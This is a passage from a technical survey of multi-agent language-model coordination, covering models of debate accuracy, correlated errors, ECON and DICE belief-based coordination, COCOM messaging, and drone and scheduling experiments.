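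The more important assumption is that every answer counts equally, whatever argument comes with it. In the treasure-chest debate, the answer 225, reached by trial and error, and the answer 595, reached by subtraction, would each add exactly 1 to a weight. An agent in this model cannot recognise a good argument, but allowing agents to do so is the main reason to send explanations rather than bare answers.

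*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this ability to the model. Each agent also privately critiques what it has read, and if its critiques tend to favour the truth, its expected belief rises. Suppose the agent in the example adds one more unit of weight to whichever answer its critique supports, and the critique is right 80% of the time. The expected weights become 8.6 and 5.4, and the expected belief rises to about 0.61. If the critique were right only 60% of the time, the expected belief would stay at 0.6.

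### When debate can beat the first vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, build their whole model on the idea that some responses are more convincing than others. They assume that each question has a true interpretation $\theta^*$, which they call a latent concept, and that agents are unsure which interpretation is the true one. An agent that reads responses $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ to a question $x$ updates its belief in each interpretation $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

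$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Each response counts in proportion to how well it fits an interpretation. Suppose an agent considers two interpretations equally likely after reading the question. It then reads one response that is ten times as likely under the true interpretation as under the false one, and two that are each twice as likely under the false one. The odds in favour of the true interpretation are now $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2.5$, a probability of about 71%, so the one strong response outweighs the two weaker ones that favour the false interpretation.

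Hu and colleagues prove that the final result of a debate is more likely to be correct than the first majority vote, under these assumptions:

- Agents answer correctly more often under the true interpretation than under any other.
- The question itself is most likely under the true interpretation.
- No agent rules out any interpretation completely at the start.
- Given the interpretation, the agents' responses are independent, and an agent's next response depends only on the interpretation and the agent itself.
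- At least one initial response is more likely under the true interpretation than under any other. This response acts as a correct "seed".

The theorem relies on a supporting result that a set of responses with a correct seed leads to more correct answers in the next round than a set without one. Under the update rule, this isn't true for every pair of sets. For example, if one set has a seed that favours the truth by only 1.1 to 1 and two responses that each favour the false interpretation by 10 to 1, the odds of the truth are about 0.01. If the other set has no seed and three responses that each favour the false interpretation by 1.1 to 1, the odds are about 0.75. With two interpretations, the result holds if the other responses are the same in both sets.

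The model also allows a persuasive mistake to overturn a correct majority. Two correct responses that each favour the truth by 2 to 1 are outweighed by one wrong response that favours the false interpretation by 10 to 1. The outcome depends on how accurately the reader judges the responses. If it judged them perfectly and chose the best-supported answer, it would do at least as well as any vote on the same responses, because it could choose to count them as votes.

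In Hu and colleagues' experiments, groups of seven agents, all running on the same model within a group, judged answers and solved reasoning tasks. Debate was more accurate than a majority vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, equally accurate in one and less accurate in six. Compared with voting, debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by about 4 points on LLMBar and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by about 8 on BIG-Bench. Many of the other differences were smaller than the standard errors. The assumptions evidently do not hold for every model and task.

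Independence is the assumption most clearly at risk, because agents that have read the same messages no longer respond independently. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases would violate it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar model to explain how diverse responses can strengthen a correct interpretation, while correlated ones can entrench a shared misconception. If three agents repeat a single mistake that favours the false interpretation by 2 to 1, a reader that treats their responses as independent will multiply the odds and get 8 to 1.

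*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different conditions. Debate neither helps nor hurts on average when similar agents exchange answers and weigh them all equally, but it can correct errors when one agent has a correct and convincing response. It is hard to tell which condition applies to a given question without already knowing the answer.

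Yoa and colleagues propose that one agent answer alone and consult another only when it is uncertain. Suppose the first agent is uncertain on a fraction $u$ of questions, the second supplies a correct seed on at least a fraction $s$ of those, and each seed raises the first agent's accuracy by at least $\delta$. They prove that the first agent's overall accuracy rises by at least $us\delta$. With uncertainty on 30% of questions, seeds on half of those and a 20-point improvement from each seed, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof assumes that consultations without a seed do not lower accuracy on average.

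### When corrections lower accuracy

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models the harm directly. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer becomes right with probability $a$, and an agent with a right answer becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a fraction $p$ of agents are right, the expected change in one round is

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b.$$

The change is zero when $p$ equals

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Debate raises individual accuracy if it starts below this threshold and lowers it if it starts above. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right agent is to be misled, and the threshold is 75%. Above 75%, there are too few wrong agents for the corrections to make up for the agents misled. If 85 of 100 agents are right, a round corrects 4.5 agents on average and misleads 8.5.

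| Round of answers | Starting at 50% | Starting at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| Second | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| Third | 66.0% | 78.6% |
| Fourth | 69.6% | 77.2% |

When $a + b$ is above 0 and at most 1, each round multiplies the distance to the threshold by $1 - a - b$. Choi and colleagues tested an idealised debate in which an agent keeps its answer once it is correct. This rule sets $b$ to zero and moves the threshold to 100%, but applying it requires knowing which answers are correct.

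The model treats $a$ and $b$ as constants, but real agents are likely to respond to how many others disagree with them. If an agent's chance of switching is proportional to the share of agents who hold the other answer, $a$ becomes $kp$ and $b$ becomes $k(1-p)$ for some constant $k$. The expected change is then $(1-p)kp - pk(1-p) = 0$, so accuracy stays the same on average, as in Choi and colleagues' model.

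If majorities are more persuasive than their share alone would suggest, debate strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. For instance, if wrong agents switch with probability $kp^2$ and right agents with probability $k(1-p)^2$, the expected change in the share of right agents, $p$, is $kp(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive only when more than half the agents are right. Individual agents improve on questions that the majority gets right, but a vote would have chosen the same answers without any discussion.

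It is also hard to measure $a$ and $b$ from a debate transcript. An agent that answers again at random sometimes changes from wrong to right and sometimes from right to wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, it has an apparent $a$ of 0.6, an apparent $b$ of 0.4 and a threshold of 60%, even though no other agent has influenced it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends comparing the changes in a debate with those of agents that answer again without reading anything.

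### Correlated errors in a vote

Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question reach a correct majority 68.3% of the time. If debate leads them all to give the same answer every time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

Between these extremes, researchers often describe a group by its effective size. For $K$ agents whose answers have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, this is

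$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}.$$

This is the number of independent answers whose average would have the same variance as the group's. With $\rho = 0.5$, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise this number above two. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes.

Agents' answers can be correlated before they exchange any messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured an average correlation of 0.49 among 16 separately generated answers from Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. This gives an effective size of about 1.9, meaning the 16 answers carry about as much information as 1.9 uncorrelated ones. Part of the correlation comes from differences in question difficulty, since every copy of a model tends to get the hard questions wrong and the easy ones right.

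Imitation makes the agents' answers more correlated. Suppose that in each round, every agent has a fixed chance of copying another randomly chosen agent's answer and otherwise keeps its own. Average accuracy doesn't change, because agents copy right and wrong answers in proportion to how common they are. But the answers become more alike until everyone agrees, and the majority is then only as accurate as a single agent was at the start. With five agents, independent first answers and a 50% chance of copying, the effective size falls from 5 to about 3.0 after one round and 1.8 after three.

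Real debates show a similar pattern. On one benchmark, Hu and colleagues found that the number of correct agents in groups of seven varied widely at first but clustered at zero and seven within two rounds. Unanimity after a debate is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among agents that answered separately.

### Three routes to a gain

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which a group can gain, but does not claim that the list is complete. One is divided evidence, as in the exclusive-or example, where an agent cannot answer from its own evidence and gets the rest through messages.

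Another is outside verification, such as running a program's tests before accepting a change to it. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of the changes that correct a mistake but only 20% of the changes that introduce one. With the earlier rates, $a$ falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and $b$ falls from 0.1 to 0.02, so the threshold rises from 75% to about 93%. If the verifier never accepted a harmful change, the threshold would be 100%. The verifier also supplies information from outside the conversation, which the result about shared evidence excludes. But a single agent with the same verifier could generate many answers and keep one that passes, so a fair comparison gives the verifier to both the single agent and the group.

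The remaining option is to combine models that make different mistakes. If a mixed group lowers the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.2, the effective size of five agents rises from about 1.7 to 2.8. Models with different names may still make the same mistakes, so the correlation has to be measured. This gain also comes from the vote rather than the messages, so a mixed group gets it without talking. A debate among those models is worth its tokens only if it is more accurate than that vote.

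## Experiments that replace messages with learned beliefs

An agent has less reason to read its teammates' messages if it can predict what they will write. Xie and colleagues built ECON (Efficient Coordination via Nash Equilibrium) on this idea and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. A coordinator still links the answering agents, so the experiments compare more communication with less, rather than with none.

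### How ECON answers a question

The standard system runs four copies of one language model: a coordinator and three answering agents. It handles a question in four steps.

1. The coordinator reads the question and writes a short strategy and an answer format. Its prompt asks for at most 50 tokens, and the system rejects anything over 70.
2. Each agent has a belief network, a small neural network separate from the language model. It turns the agent's own history and current observation into a list of numbers, the belief state, and uses that to choose two settings for the language model.
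3. Each agent answers alone, using the question, the strategy and its own settings.
4. The coordinator reads all the answers and merges them into a final output.

In one example, the agents must find the total cost of three $12 pizzas with a 20% tip. The coordinator's strategy is to calculate the subtotal and add 20% of it, and its format lists three equations with the numbers left blank. Together, the strategy and format take 35 tokens and leave the agents little to do but arithmetic.

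One of the two settings is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The belief network computes it as

$$T_i = T_{\min} + (T_{\max} - T_{\min})\,\sigma(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the belief state and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With the published limits of 0.1 and 2.0, a $z_i$ of 0 gives a temperature of 1.05, and a $z_i$ of −2 gives about 0.33. The other setting has the same form and runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Xie and colleagues call it a repetition penalty in their main text but list it as "top-p" in their table of notation. Top-p restricts the model to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$, and the range fits that reading better.

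Training adjusts the belief networks and leaves the language models unchanged. A shared belief encoder combines all the agents' belief states into one representation of the group. A mixing network combines each agent's prediction of future reward into a prediction for the whole team. Its design ensures that a higher prediction for one agent never lowers the team's prediction. Training uses the errors in these predictions to update the networks.

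Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three scores: how similar its output is to the coordinator's final output, how well it does the task in the coordinator's assessment, and how much it contributes to the joint solution. In most configurations the weights start at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so an agent that scores 0.9, 1 and 0.5 receives 0.86. The similarity score rewards agreement with the final output even when that output is wrong, so training could make the agents' mistakes more alike.

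### Bayesian Nash equilibrium and the regret bounds

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends this to agents that lack some of each other's private information. Each holds beliefs about what the others know, and its strategy is the best available given those beliefs and the others' strategies. Formally, strategies $\pi_1^*, \ldots, \pi_N^*$ form such an equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $\pi_i'$,

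$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\left[U_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*, \theta_i, \theta_{-i})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\left[U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*, \theta_i, \theta_{-i})\right].$$

Here $U_i$ is the agent's long-run reward, $\theta_i$ is its private information (in ECON, its own history) and the subscript $-i$ stands for all other agents. Xie and colleagues model the team as a Dec-POMDP and prove that an equilibrium exists.

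An equilibrium need not be the best outcome. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an extension of ECON by an overlapping team, gives an example with two agents that each choose L or R. Each earns 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing R is an equilibrium because an agent that switched alone would earn nothing, but both would earn more if they both chose L.

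The ECON paper also bounds the regret, which is the total reward that the agents lose, relative to the equilibrium, over $T$ steps of learning. For $N$ agents and a discount factor $\gamma$, which gives later rewards less weight, ECON's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{N\sqrt{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $T$ rises from 100 to 10,000, this bound grows only tenfold, so the average loss per step falls to a tenth. For debate, Xie and colleagues derive regret that grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss never disappears. The bound for ECON requires that:

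- rewards have a fixed upper limit;
- each agent's beliefs about the group stay close to the coordinator's;
- belief updates are stable, and errors in the predicted rewards do not build up too fast;
- the set of possible policies is convex and compact, the reward changes smoothly with the policy, and the learning rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

The published training settings give fixed learning rates and no schedule for shrinking them, so the last condition may not hold in the experiments.

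The bigger problem is that the result for debate assumes that one agent's gain is another's loss, and that agents must keep randomising so that opponents cannot exploit them. The experiments compare ECON with debates that follow Du and colleagues, in which the agents share the goal of answering correctly and run on fixed models that do not learn from one question to the next. The theorem therefore compares cooperative learners with competitive ones, and has no bearing on either method's token use or its accuracy on a given question.

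The *DICE* paper also limits the bound for ECON to learning that converges to one fixed equilibrium. If learning keeps reaching a worse equilibrium with probability at least $p_0$, and the team loses $\Delta_W$ each time, regret grows by at least $p_0\Delta_W$ per step. In the example, the team earns 2 when both choose L and 1.4 when both choose R. If both choose R a fifth of the time, regret grows by 0.12 per step indefinitely, the same linear growth that the ECON paper attributes to debate.

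### Accuracy and tokens compared with debate

The ECON experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, on four sets of math problems and one of commonsense questions. For three math benchmarks, Xie and colleagues report average tokens as well as accuracy. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Benchmark | Three-round debate | Vote over 64 answers | ECON |
|---|---|---|---|
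| MATH | 71.6% with 2,155 tokens | 67.4% with 11,917 | 81.5% with 1,630 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% with 1,392 tokens | 89.6% with 9,574 | 92.7% with 1,132 |
| GSM-Hard | 42.0% with 3,031 tokens | 39.8% with 16,725 | 51.4% with 1,519 |

Two Mixtral models bring the number of combinations to nine. ECON was more accurate than debate in all of them, by 2.4 to 9.9 points, and used 12% to 50% fewer tokens. The paper gives the average reduction as 21.4%, although the average calculated from its table is about 22.5%.

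According to the abstract, ECON outperforms existing multi-model approaches by 11.2% on average. The results section instead gives 11.2% as the improvement over Tree of Thoughts, in which a single model searches over partial solutions. It reports a 6.4% improvement over rStar, which it classes as a multi-model method.

On TravelPlanner, where a trip plan fails if it breaks any constraint, ECON with GPT-4 Turbo produced a valid plan for 9.3% of the test queries when the agents had to gather the information themselves, compared with 3.7% for three-round debate. When the agents received the information in advance, the rates were 15.2% for ECON and 7.1% for debate.

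Much of ECON's performance seems to come from the coordinator. With Llama 3.1 8B in every role, ECON scored 29.9% on GSM-Hard. With a 70B coordinator and the same 8B answering agents, it scored 48.7%, close to the 51.4% of an all-70B team. On MATH, the larger coordinator raised accuracy from 60.4% to 67.7%, about a third of the way to the all-70B team's 81.5%. A single coordinator can also become a bottleneck. Adding answering agents beyond four brought little improvement, and sometimes a decline, until Xie and colleagues added more coordinators. Nine answering agents under three coordinators and a central model did 18.1% better than the standard team.

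### The complete-information test

To find out what the answering agents lose by not reading each other, Xie and colleagues added what they call "direct complete interaction" to ECON. They report that performance rose by 1.1% and token use by 42.4%. The underlying table covers six pairs of model and benchmark:

| Llama 3.1 model and benchmark | Ordinary ECON | With complete information | Change in points | Extra tokens |
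|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GSM8K | 80.3 | 81.4 | +1.1 | 35.6% |
| 70B, GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.1 | −0.6 | 42.7% |
| 8B, GSM-Hard | 29.9 | 30.2 | +0.3 | 62.3% |
| 70B, GSM-Hard | 51.4 | 53.6 | +2.2 | 40.9% |
| 8B, MATH | 60.4 | 59.6 | −0.8 | 33.8% |
| 70B, MATH | 81.5 | 83.1 | +1.6 | 39.4% |

Accuracy rose in four pairs and fell in two, with an average change of 0.6 percentage points. The reported 1.1% is the average relative change, where each change is divided by the ordinary score.

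This reading is an inference, because the original columns are labelled "Complete Info" and "Consumption", and the second contains accuracies as well as token percentages. The second column almost certainly describes ordinary ECON, since two of its accuracies, 51.4 and 81.5, match ECON's scores in the main comparison. The reported averages are also correct only if the columns are read this way.

The baseline scores in this test differ from those elsewhere in the paper. Ordinary ECON with the 70B model scores 96.7% on GSM8K here but 92.7% in the main comparison. With the 8B model it scores 80.3% here, while the paper's table of component tests implies about 87.6%. These gaps of 4 and 7 points are larger than any effect in the test. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of questions alone, which is as large as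 the gain with the 8B model. The results are consistent with either a small benefit or no benefit from reading the other agents' work.

ECON also beats debate when its agents have complete information, so most of its advantage must come from differences other than whether the agents talk, such as the coordinator's strategy, the way it merges answers and the trained settings. On MATH with the 70B model, this version scores 83.1%, against 71.6% for debate. If the token percentages apply to the totals in the main comparison, it uses about 2,270 tokens per question there, slightly more than debate's 2,155. It also beats debate by about 10 points on GSM8K and 12 on GSM-Hard.

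### What a belief can convey about the case at hand

Xie and colleagues removed parts of ECON one at a time, using Llama 3.1 70B on MATH. Removing the coordinator's strategy reduced accuracy from 81.5% to 71.4%, about the level of debate, while removing only the belief encoder reduced it to 75.3%. The strategy, a short message that ECON retains, therefore contributed more to accuracy than the encoder, which combines the agents' beliefs.

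When the coordinator sent a longer message with a detailed strategy that included an answer, accuracy was lower in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and token use was higher in eight. On MATH with the 70B model, accuracy fell to 72.4% while token use doubled. One plausible reason is that agents that receive an answer in advance tend to repeat it, so the coordinator has fewer independent attempts to merge.

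A belief network computes a belief from the agent's own inputs alone, so by the data processing inequality the belief can't contain more evidence about the question than those inputs do. It may still reflect general patterns from training, such as the kind of problem on which low temperatures work well, but it reaches the language model mainly through two numbers. In the treasure-chest problem, a belief could make the agent that answered 225 sample more cautiously, but it couldn't supply the fact that the chest holds 140 rubies. Although the prompt asks agents to imagine what the others might answer, doing so adds reasoning about the same question, not information from another agent.

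Agents can also form beliefs without special training. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes CoBel-World, in which agents in a partly observable physical environment use a language model to infer what their collaborators believe. They look for likely misunderstandings to try to avoid repetitive messages and inconsistent plans. The agents still send messages, and writing out the inferences also uses tokens.

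Copies of one model have another advantage because each can ask what it would do in the other's place. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests this in one-shot games where copies know they share an identity but can't communicate. In most types of two-player game, the copies scored above the Nash equilibrium baseline, especially when they had to choose the same action. Open-weight models scored below the baseline in games that required different actions, and in "battle of the sexes", where the players want to meet but prefer different places. This makes sense because copies that reason identically tend to make the same choice, even when they need to choose differently. In team games with three actions, most models scored below the baseline, and larger models were not reliably better.

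### The cost of training

ECON's token figures cover answering questions but not the earlier training of its belief networks, which takes many runs of the whole team. The published settings specify 100 to 150 runs, or episodes, "per task" on GSM8K and 120 to 200 on MATH, depending on the model. The networks are small, with about 1.7 million adjustable parameters in most configurations, but every episode also requires calls to the coordinator and the three answering agents.

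Whether ECON saves more tokens than its training uses depends on whether "task" means a whole benchmark or a single question. On GSM8K with the 70B model, ECON uses about 260 fewer tokens per question than debate. Suppose a training episode uses as many tokens as answering one question, about 1,130. If this model's 100 episodes cover the whole benchmark, training takes about 113,000 tokens, and ECON saves that many after about 435 questions. If each of the roughly 7,500 training questions gets 100 episodes, training takes about 850 million tokens, and ECON needs more than three million questions to save that many. A single model or an untrained debate doesn't need this training.

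### Learned settings against fixed ones

The *DICE* paper, from June 2026, compares the same team with learned and with fixed settings, which the original does not. Xie and colleagues kept the coordinator and three answering agents but ran them on Qwen3-4B. To steer the agents towards a single equilibrium, they added a bonus for keeping several actions likely, which makes the agents' choices more random. In the two-choice game, enough randomness leaves only one equilibrium, but too much lowers the reward.

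On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, a single model averaged 76.4%, while three agents averaged 78.5% with fixed settings and 79.8% with learned settings. In this comparison, learning accounted for 1.3 points of the 3.4-point gain, and the rest came from having a coordinated team. When each team ran eight times and kept the best result, the team with learned settings was ahead by 1.8 points.

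Another of the paper's tests removes the added randomness, which leaves a target much like ECON's. Learning towards this older kind of target gave lower accuracy than fixed settings, which involve no learning. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, fell to 80.9%, compared with 84.0% for fixed settings under what appears to be the same eight-run procedure. On logic puzzles, accuracy was 86.3% with learning and 90.6% with fixed settings.

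Removing the coordinator also reduced accuracy on AIME24, from 86.3% to 81.7%. Allowing the coordinator longer messages helped slightly in two cooperative games. In the kitchen game Overcooked, the score with unfamiliar partners rose from 106.8 with a limit of 30 tokens to 110.6 with 70 and 111.2 with 100.

Four of the five authors also worked on ECON, so these experiments are not an independent replication. The GPT-4 results on TravelPlanner match ECON's exactly in all four settings, so they add no new evidence. Xie and colleagues expect the method to help less when all agents see the same input than when each has private information. Training took about 6 GPU-hours for the reasoning benchmarks and 12 for the interactive games.

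### Inferring a consensus from local observations

In reinforcement learning, agents usually have private information because each sees a different part of the environment. COCOM, which Li and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, combines messages with a consensus inferred from those partial views.

The consensus is a bell-shaped probability distribution over lists of numbers. During training, each agent learns to predict it from its own past observations and actions. That prediction is the only version of the consensus the agent has during play.

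An agent composes a message from its predicted consensus and its own history. Training penalises overlap between the message and the consensus, which teammates should already have, and rewards messages that carry information about teammates' actions. A gate then decides whether to send it. The gate learns from examples in which sending counts as correct if

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left[\max_u Q_j(u \mid \text{message}) - \max_u Q_j(u \mid \text{silence})\right] > \sigma,$$

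where $n$ is the number of agents and $Q_j(u)$ is the reward that teammate $j$ can expect from action $u$. This is close to the value of a message in decision theory, with the threshold $\sigma$ in place of the message's cost. The difference is that the agents estimate the values from experience, so nobody has to specify the probabilities and rewards in advance.

The limits of inference are clearest in a task called Hallway. Three agents start at random positions in corridors of 2, 6 and 10 squares that lead to a common goal. Each agent sees only its own position and can move left, move right or wait. The team earns a reward only if all three enter the goal at the same moment, and the episode ends as soon as any agent enters.

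An agent's own position is unrelated to where the others started, so it cannot learn to infer their positions from what it sees at the start. QMIX, a standard method without communication, did worst. The earlier consensus system of Xu and colleagues also did poorly, because its agents could agree to head for the goal but not on when to enter it. COCOM learned to solve the task. In one recorded episode, its agents kept their communication gates closed until they were near the goal, where timing mattered.

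A convention could in principle replace those messages. If every agent waited beside the goal and entered on the tenth step, all three would arrive together wherever they started, provided they could count steps and the episode lasted long enough. The silent methods did not produce a reliable rule like this in two million steps of training, so their failure reflects the difficulty of learning a convention as well as the lack of information.

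In StarCraft II, agents can see some of their teammates, so messages matter less. Li and colleagues found that COCOM won more often in six combat scenarios than the other methods they tested, including ones that broadcast everything. In the two StarCraft scenarios for which they report communication, a smaller share of agent pairs exchanged messages at each step with COCOM than with two other systems that filter messages. One of those systems, TMC, cut messages by a similar proportion everywhere and struggled in Hallway, where COCOM kept enough messages to finish the task. Adding COCOM to two standard learning methods also improved their results in a simulated football exercise.

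## Experiments in which agents decide separately or read each other's work

ECON and COCOM reduce the need for messages by training agents to anticipate one another. In other experiments, agents discuss a problem freely and then act on their own conclusions, or send no messages and read each other's work instead. In a study presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, Wu and Ito tested whether agents do better after a discussion when each chooses its own action or when all must follow a vote.

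### Drones that vote and drones that choose

In Wu and Ito's main simulation, each language model controls one drone on a 10-by-10 grid. Up to three disasters are active at a time, and they can move, worsen or ease between rounds. In every round the agents receive a text report, which may be incomplete or contradictory, and write one or two messages each. Under the binding vote (their "explicit consensus"), all the drones fly to the cell with the most votes. Under separate choice ("implicit consensus"), each agent reads the discussion and picks a cell for its own drone. Wu and Ito ran each setting five times, for 20 to 30 rounds per run.

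Coverage is the share of active disasters that at least one drone attends. Delay is the average number of rounds before a drone reaches a new severe disaster.

| Condition | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, then separate choice | 95.2% | 0.22 |
| The same, with identical roles | 89.2% | 0.32 |
| Separate choice without discussion | 84.3% | 0.25 |
| Random choice | 75.4% | 0.17 |
| Discussion, then a binding vote | 67.9% | 1.32 |
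| A single agent | 62.8% | 1.62 |

The vote does badly because it sends every drone to one place. If there are fires at three sites, the winning site gets the whole fleet and the other two get nothing. When agents choose separately, they can use the discussion to divide the sites among themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and Ito report that once one or two drones had committed to a site, others often headed for a different one. The agents' roles also lead them to different sites, since a medical drone puts casualties first while an infrastructure drone protects power lines and roads.

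The scoring adds to the vote's disadvantage because it penalizes a team when more than two drones gather at one site while another disaster has none. A team of three or more drones bound by a vote therefore incurs the penalty whenever two disasters are active.

Drones communicate in both main conditions, so the 27-point gap between the conditions measures the coverage lost by requiring all drones to go to one cell. Comparing separate choice with and without discussion gives a better measure of the effect of messages, which raised coverage by about 11 points. Drones that did not communicate and drones that moved at random both covered more disasters than drones that talked and then voted.

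The exact coverage figures are hard to interpret. If 30 drones each picked one of the 100 cells at random, they would reach a given disaster only about 26% of the time in any one round, so 75.4% is surprisingly high. The random drones may have chosen from fewer cells, or coverage may build up over several rounds. An appendix to the paper defines coverage differently, as the share of disasters contained within two rounds.

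Small differences between conditions may also be noise. When all agents have identical roles, the labelled level of role diversity should make no difference, but coverage ranges from 85.3% to 91.7% across the three labels. Separate choice beat the vote by much more than this 6.4-point range. It also did better with every model in a test with 30 drones, by between 17 points with DeepSeek-V3 (98% against 81%) and 36 points with Llama 2 (93.5% against 57.5%). All the models date from 2023 to early 2025.

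### Deviation and the inverted U

Wu and Ito expect a group to perform best with a moderate amount of disagreement. To test this, they measure how far each agent strays from the group's most popular action. On the grid, if $(x_\mu, y_\mu)$ is the most popular cell, the deviation of agent $i$ and the group's average deviation are

$$d_i = |x_i - x_\mu| + |y_i - y_\mu|, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

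Suppose three of five drones go to cell (2, 3), one goes to (2, 5) and one to (6, 4). Their deviations are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5, so the average is 1.4.

The proposed relation between deviation and performance is an inverted U. The group overlooks all but one site when there is no deviation, and the drones scatter and no longer coordinate when there is too much. In the simulations, coverage was below 80% when the average deviation was near zero, peaked at deviations of about 2 to 3.5, and fell beyond that.

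This pattern doesn't establish that moderate disagreement causes good performance, because deviation also depends on where the disasters are. If four drones split evenly between two sites, their average deviation is 0.5 when the sites are neighbours and 5 when they are ten steps apart, even though the drones have divided the work equally well in both cases.

The experimenters controlled the agents' roles, and coverage rose as the roles became more varied, with no later decline. When agents chose separately, coverage was 91.8% if all had the same role, 96.8% with two or three roles, and 96.9% with more roles, some of them in conflict.

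Wu and Ito also built a simple mathematical model in which agents drift towards the group's average and towards a moving target, with random noise added. More noise usually made performance steadily worse, although a little helped when the pull towards the target was strong. They conclude that useful disagreement has to come from differences in what agents know or prioritise, rather than from random deviation.

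### Misinformation and public goods

In the second simulation, defenders try to stop false claims from spreading through a network of 50 nodes. Each defender can check up to three nodes per round. Under a binding vote, the whole team checks the same nodes, while defenders who choose separately can check different ones. At the end, 46.0% of the network was misinformed under the vote and 28.6% under separate choice. The gap was 5 percentage points when the adversary rarely introduced new claims and 27 when it did so nearly every round.

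Three defenders who choose separately can also check up to nine different nodes, while a team bound by a vote can check only three. The defenders who chose separately seem to have used little of this extra capacity, since they checked a reported average of 2.8 different nodes per round, compared with 2.2 under the vote.

In the third simulation, agents contributed to a public good that paid out only if their total contribution reached a changing threshold. They succeeded in 76.5% of rounds when a vote set one equal contribution for all, and in 89.4% when each agent decided separately. Covering several sites cannot explain this result. It is plausibly because a vote based on a false rumour about the threshold makes every contribution wrong in the same direction, while separate misjudgements partly cancel out.

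Wu and Ito also report a larger disparity between contributions in this simulation under the vote (0.190) than under separate choice (0.125). This is puzzling because, under their rules, the vote makes everyone contribute the same amount, so either the measure or the procedure must differ from its description.

In all three simulations, the whole team must follow the single action or plan that wins the vote. Real teams can also make binding agreements that give each member a different job, such as sending one drone to each fire. Such an agreement could combine commitment with full coverage, but the experiments don't include one. Wu and Ito call their study exploratory and suggest manager agents as a comparison for future work.

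### Coordination through traces

Agents that share a workspace can coordinate without discussion through stigmergy, in which each agent responds to traces others have left. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the classic example of an ant that lays a chemical trail on its way back from food. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, though no ant has addressed a signal to another.

Sometimes the work itself is the trace, as when a half-built column in a termite nest prompts other termites to finish it. Biologists call this sematectonic stigmergy. In marker-based stigmergy, the animal leaves a separate signal, such as an ant's trail. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* takes this distinction from Guy Theraulaz and Eric Bonabeau. In a team of language models, a half-finished schedule is a trace of the first kind, and a note that reads "I am working on Tuesday" is a marker.

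### A shared schedule without messages

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, tested coordination through an unfinished piece of work. The task is to fit meetings into rooms over five days, so that every meeting has a place and nobody has to attend two at once. The schedule has 20 blocks of two hours, and a program gives each block a "pressure" score that measures how bad it is:

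$$P_{\text{block}} = 1.0 \times \text{gaps} + 2.0 \times \text{overlaps} + 0.5 \times \text{imbalance}.$$

Here "gaps" is the fraction of empty slots, "overlaps" is the number of double-bookings and "imbalance" measures how unevenly the meetings use the rooms. A block with three double-bookings, a quarter of its slots empty and no imbalance has a pressure of 6.25. The score for the whole schedule also includes a penalty for unplaced meetings.

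The agents work in steps called ticks. In each tick:

1. Agents look at blocks with high pressure and propose changes to them, seeing only the block in question and the meetings that could go there.
2. The program tries out each proposal on a copy of the schedule.
3. It applies the best proposals that lower the pressure and discards the others.
4. The agents see the updated schedule in the next tick.

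Each block also has a "fitness" score, which rises after a successful change and then decays, so that agents eventually return to blocks that seemed finished. Rodriguez calls this temporal decay and compares it to the evaporation of an ant's trail.

Agents can work like this without discussing a plan as long as an improvement to one block does little damage elsewhere. Suppose a change lowers the pressure of one block by $\delta$ and raises that of each of the other $n-1$ blocks by at most $\epsilon$. The total pressure then falls whenever

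$$\delta > (n-1)\,\epsilon.$$

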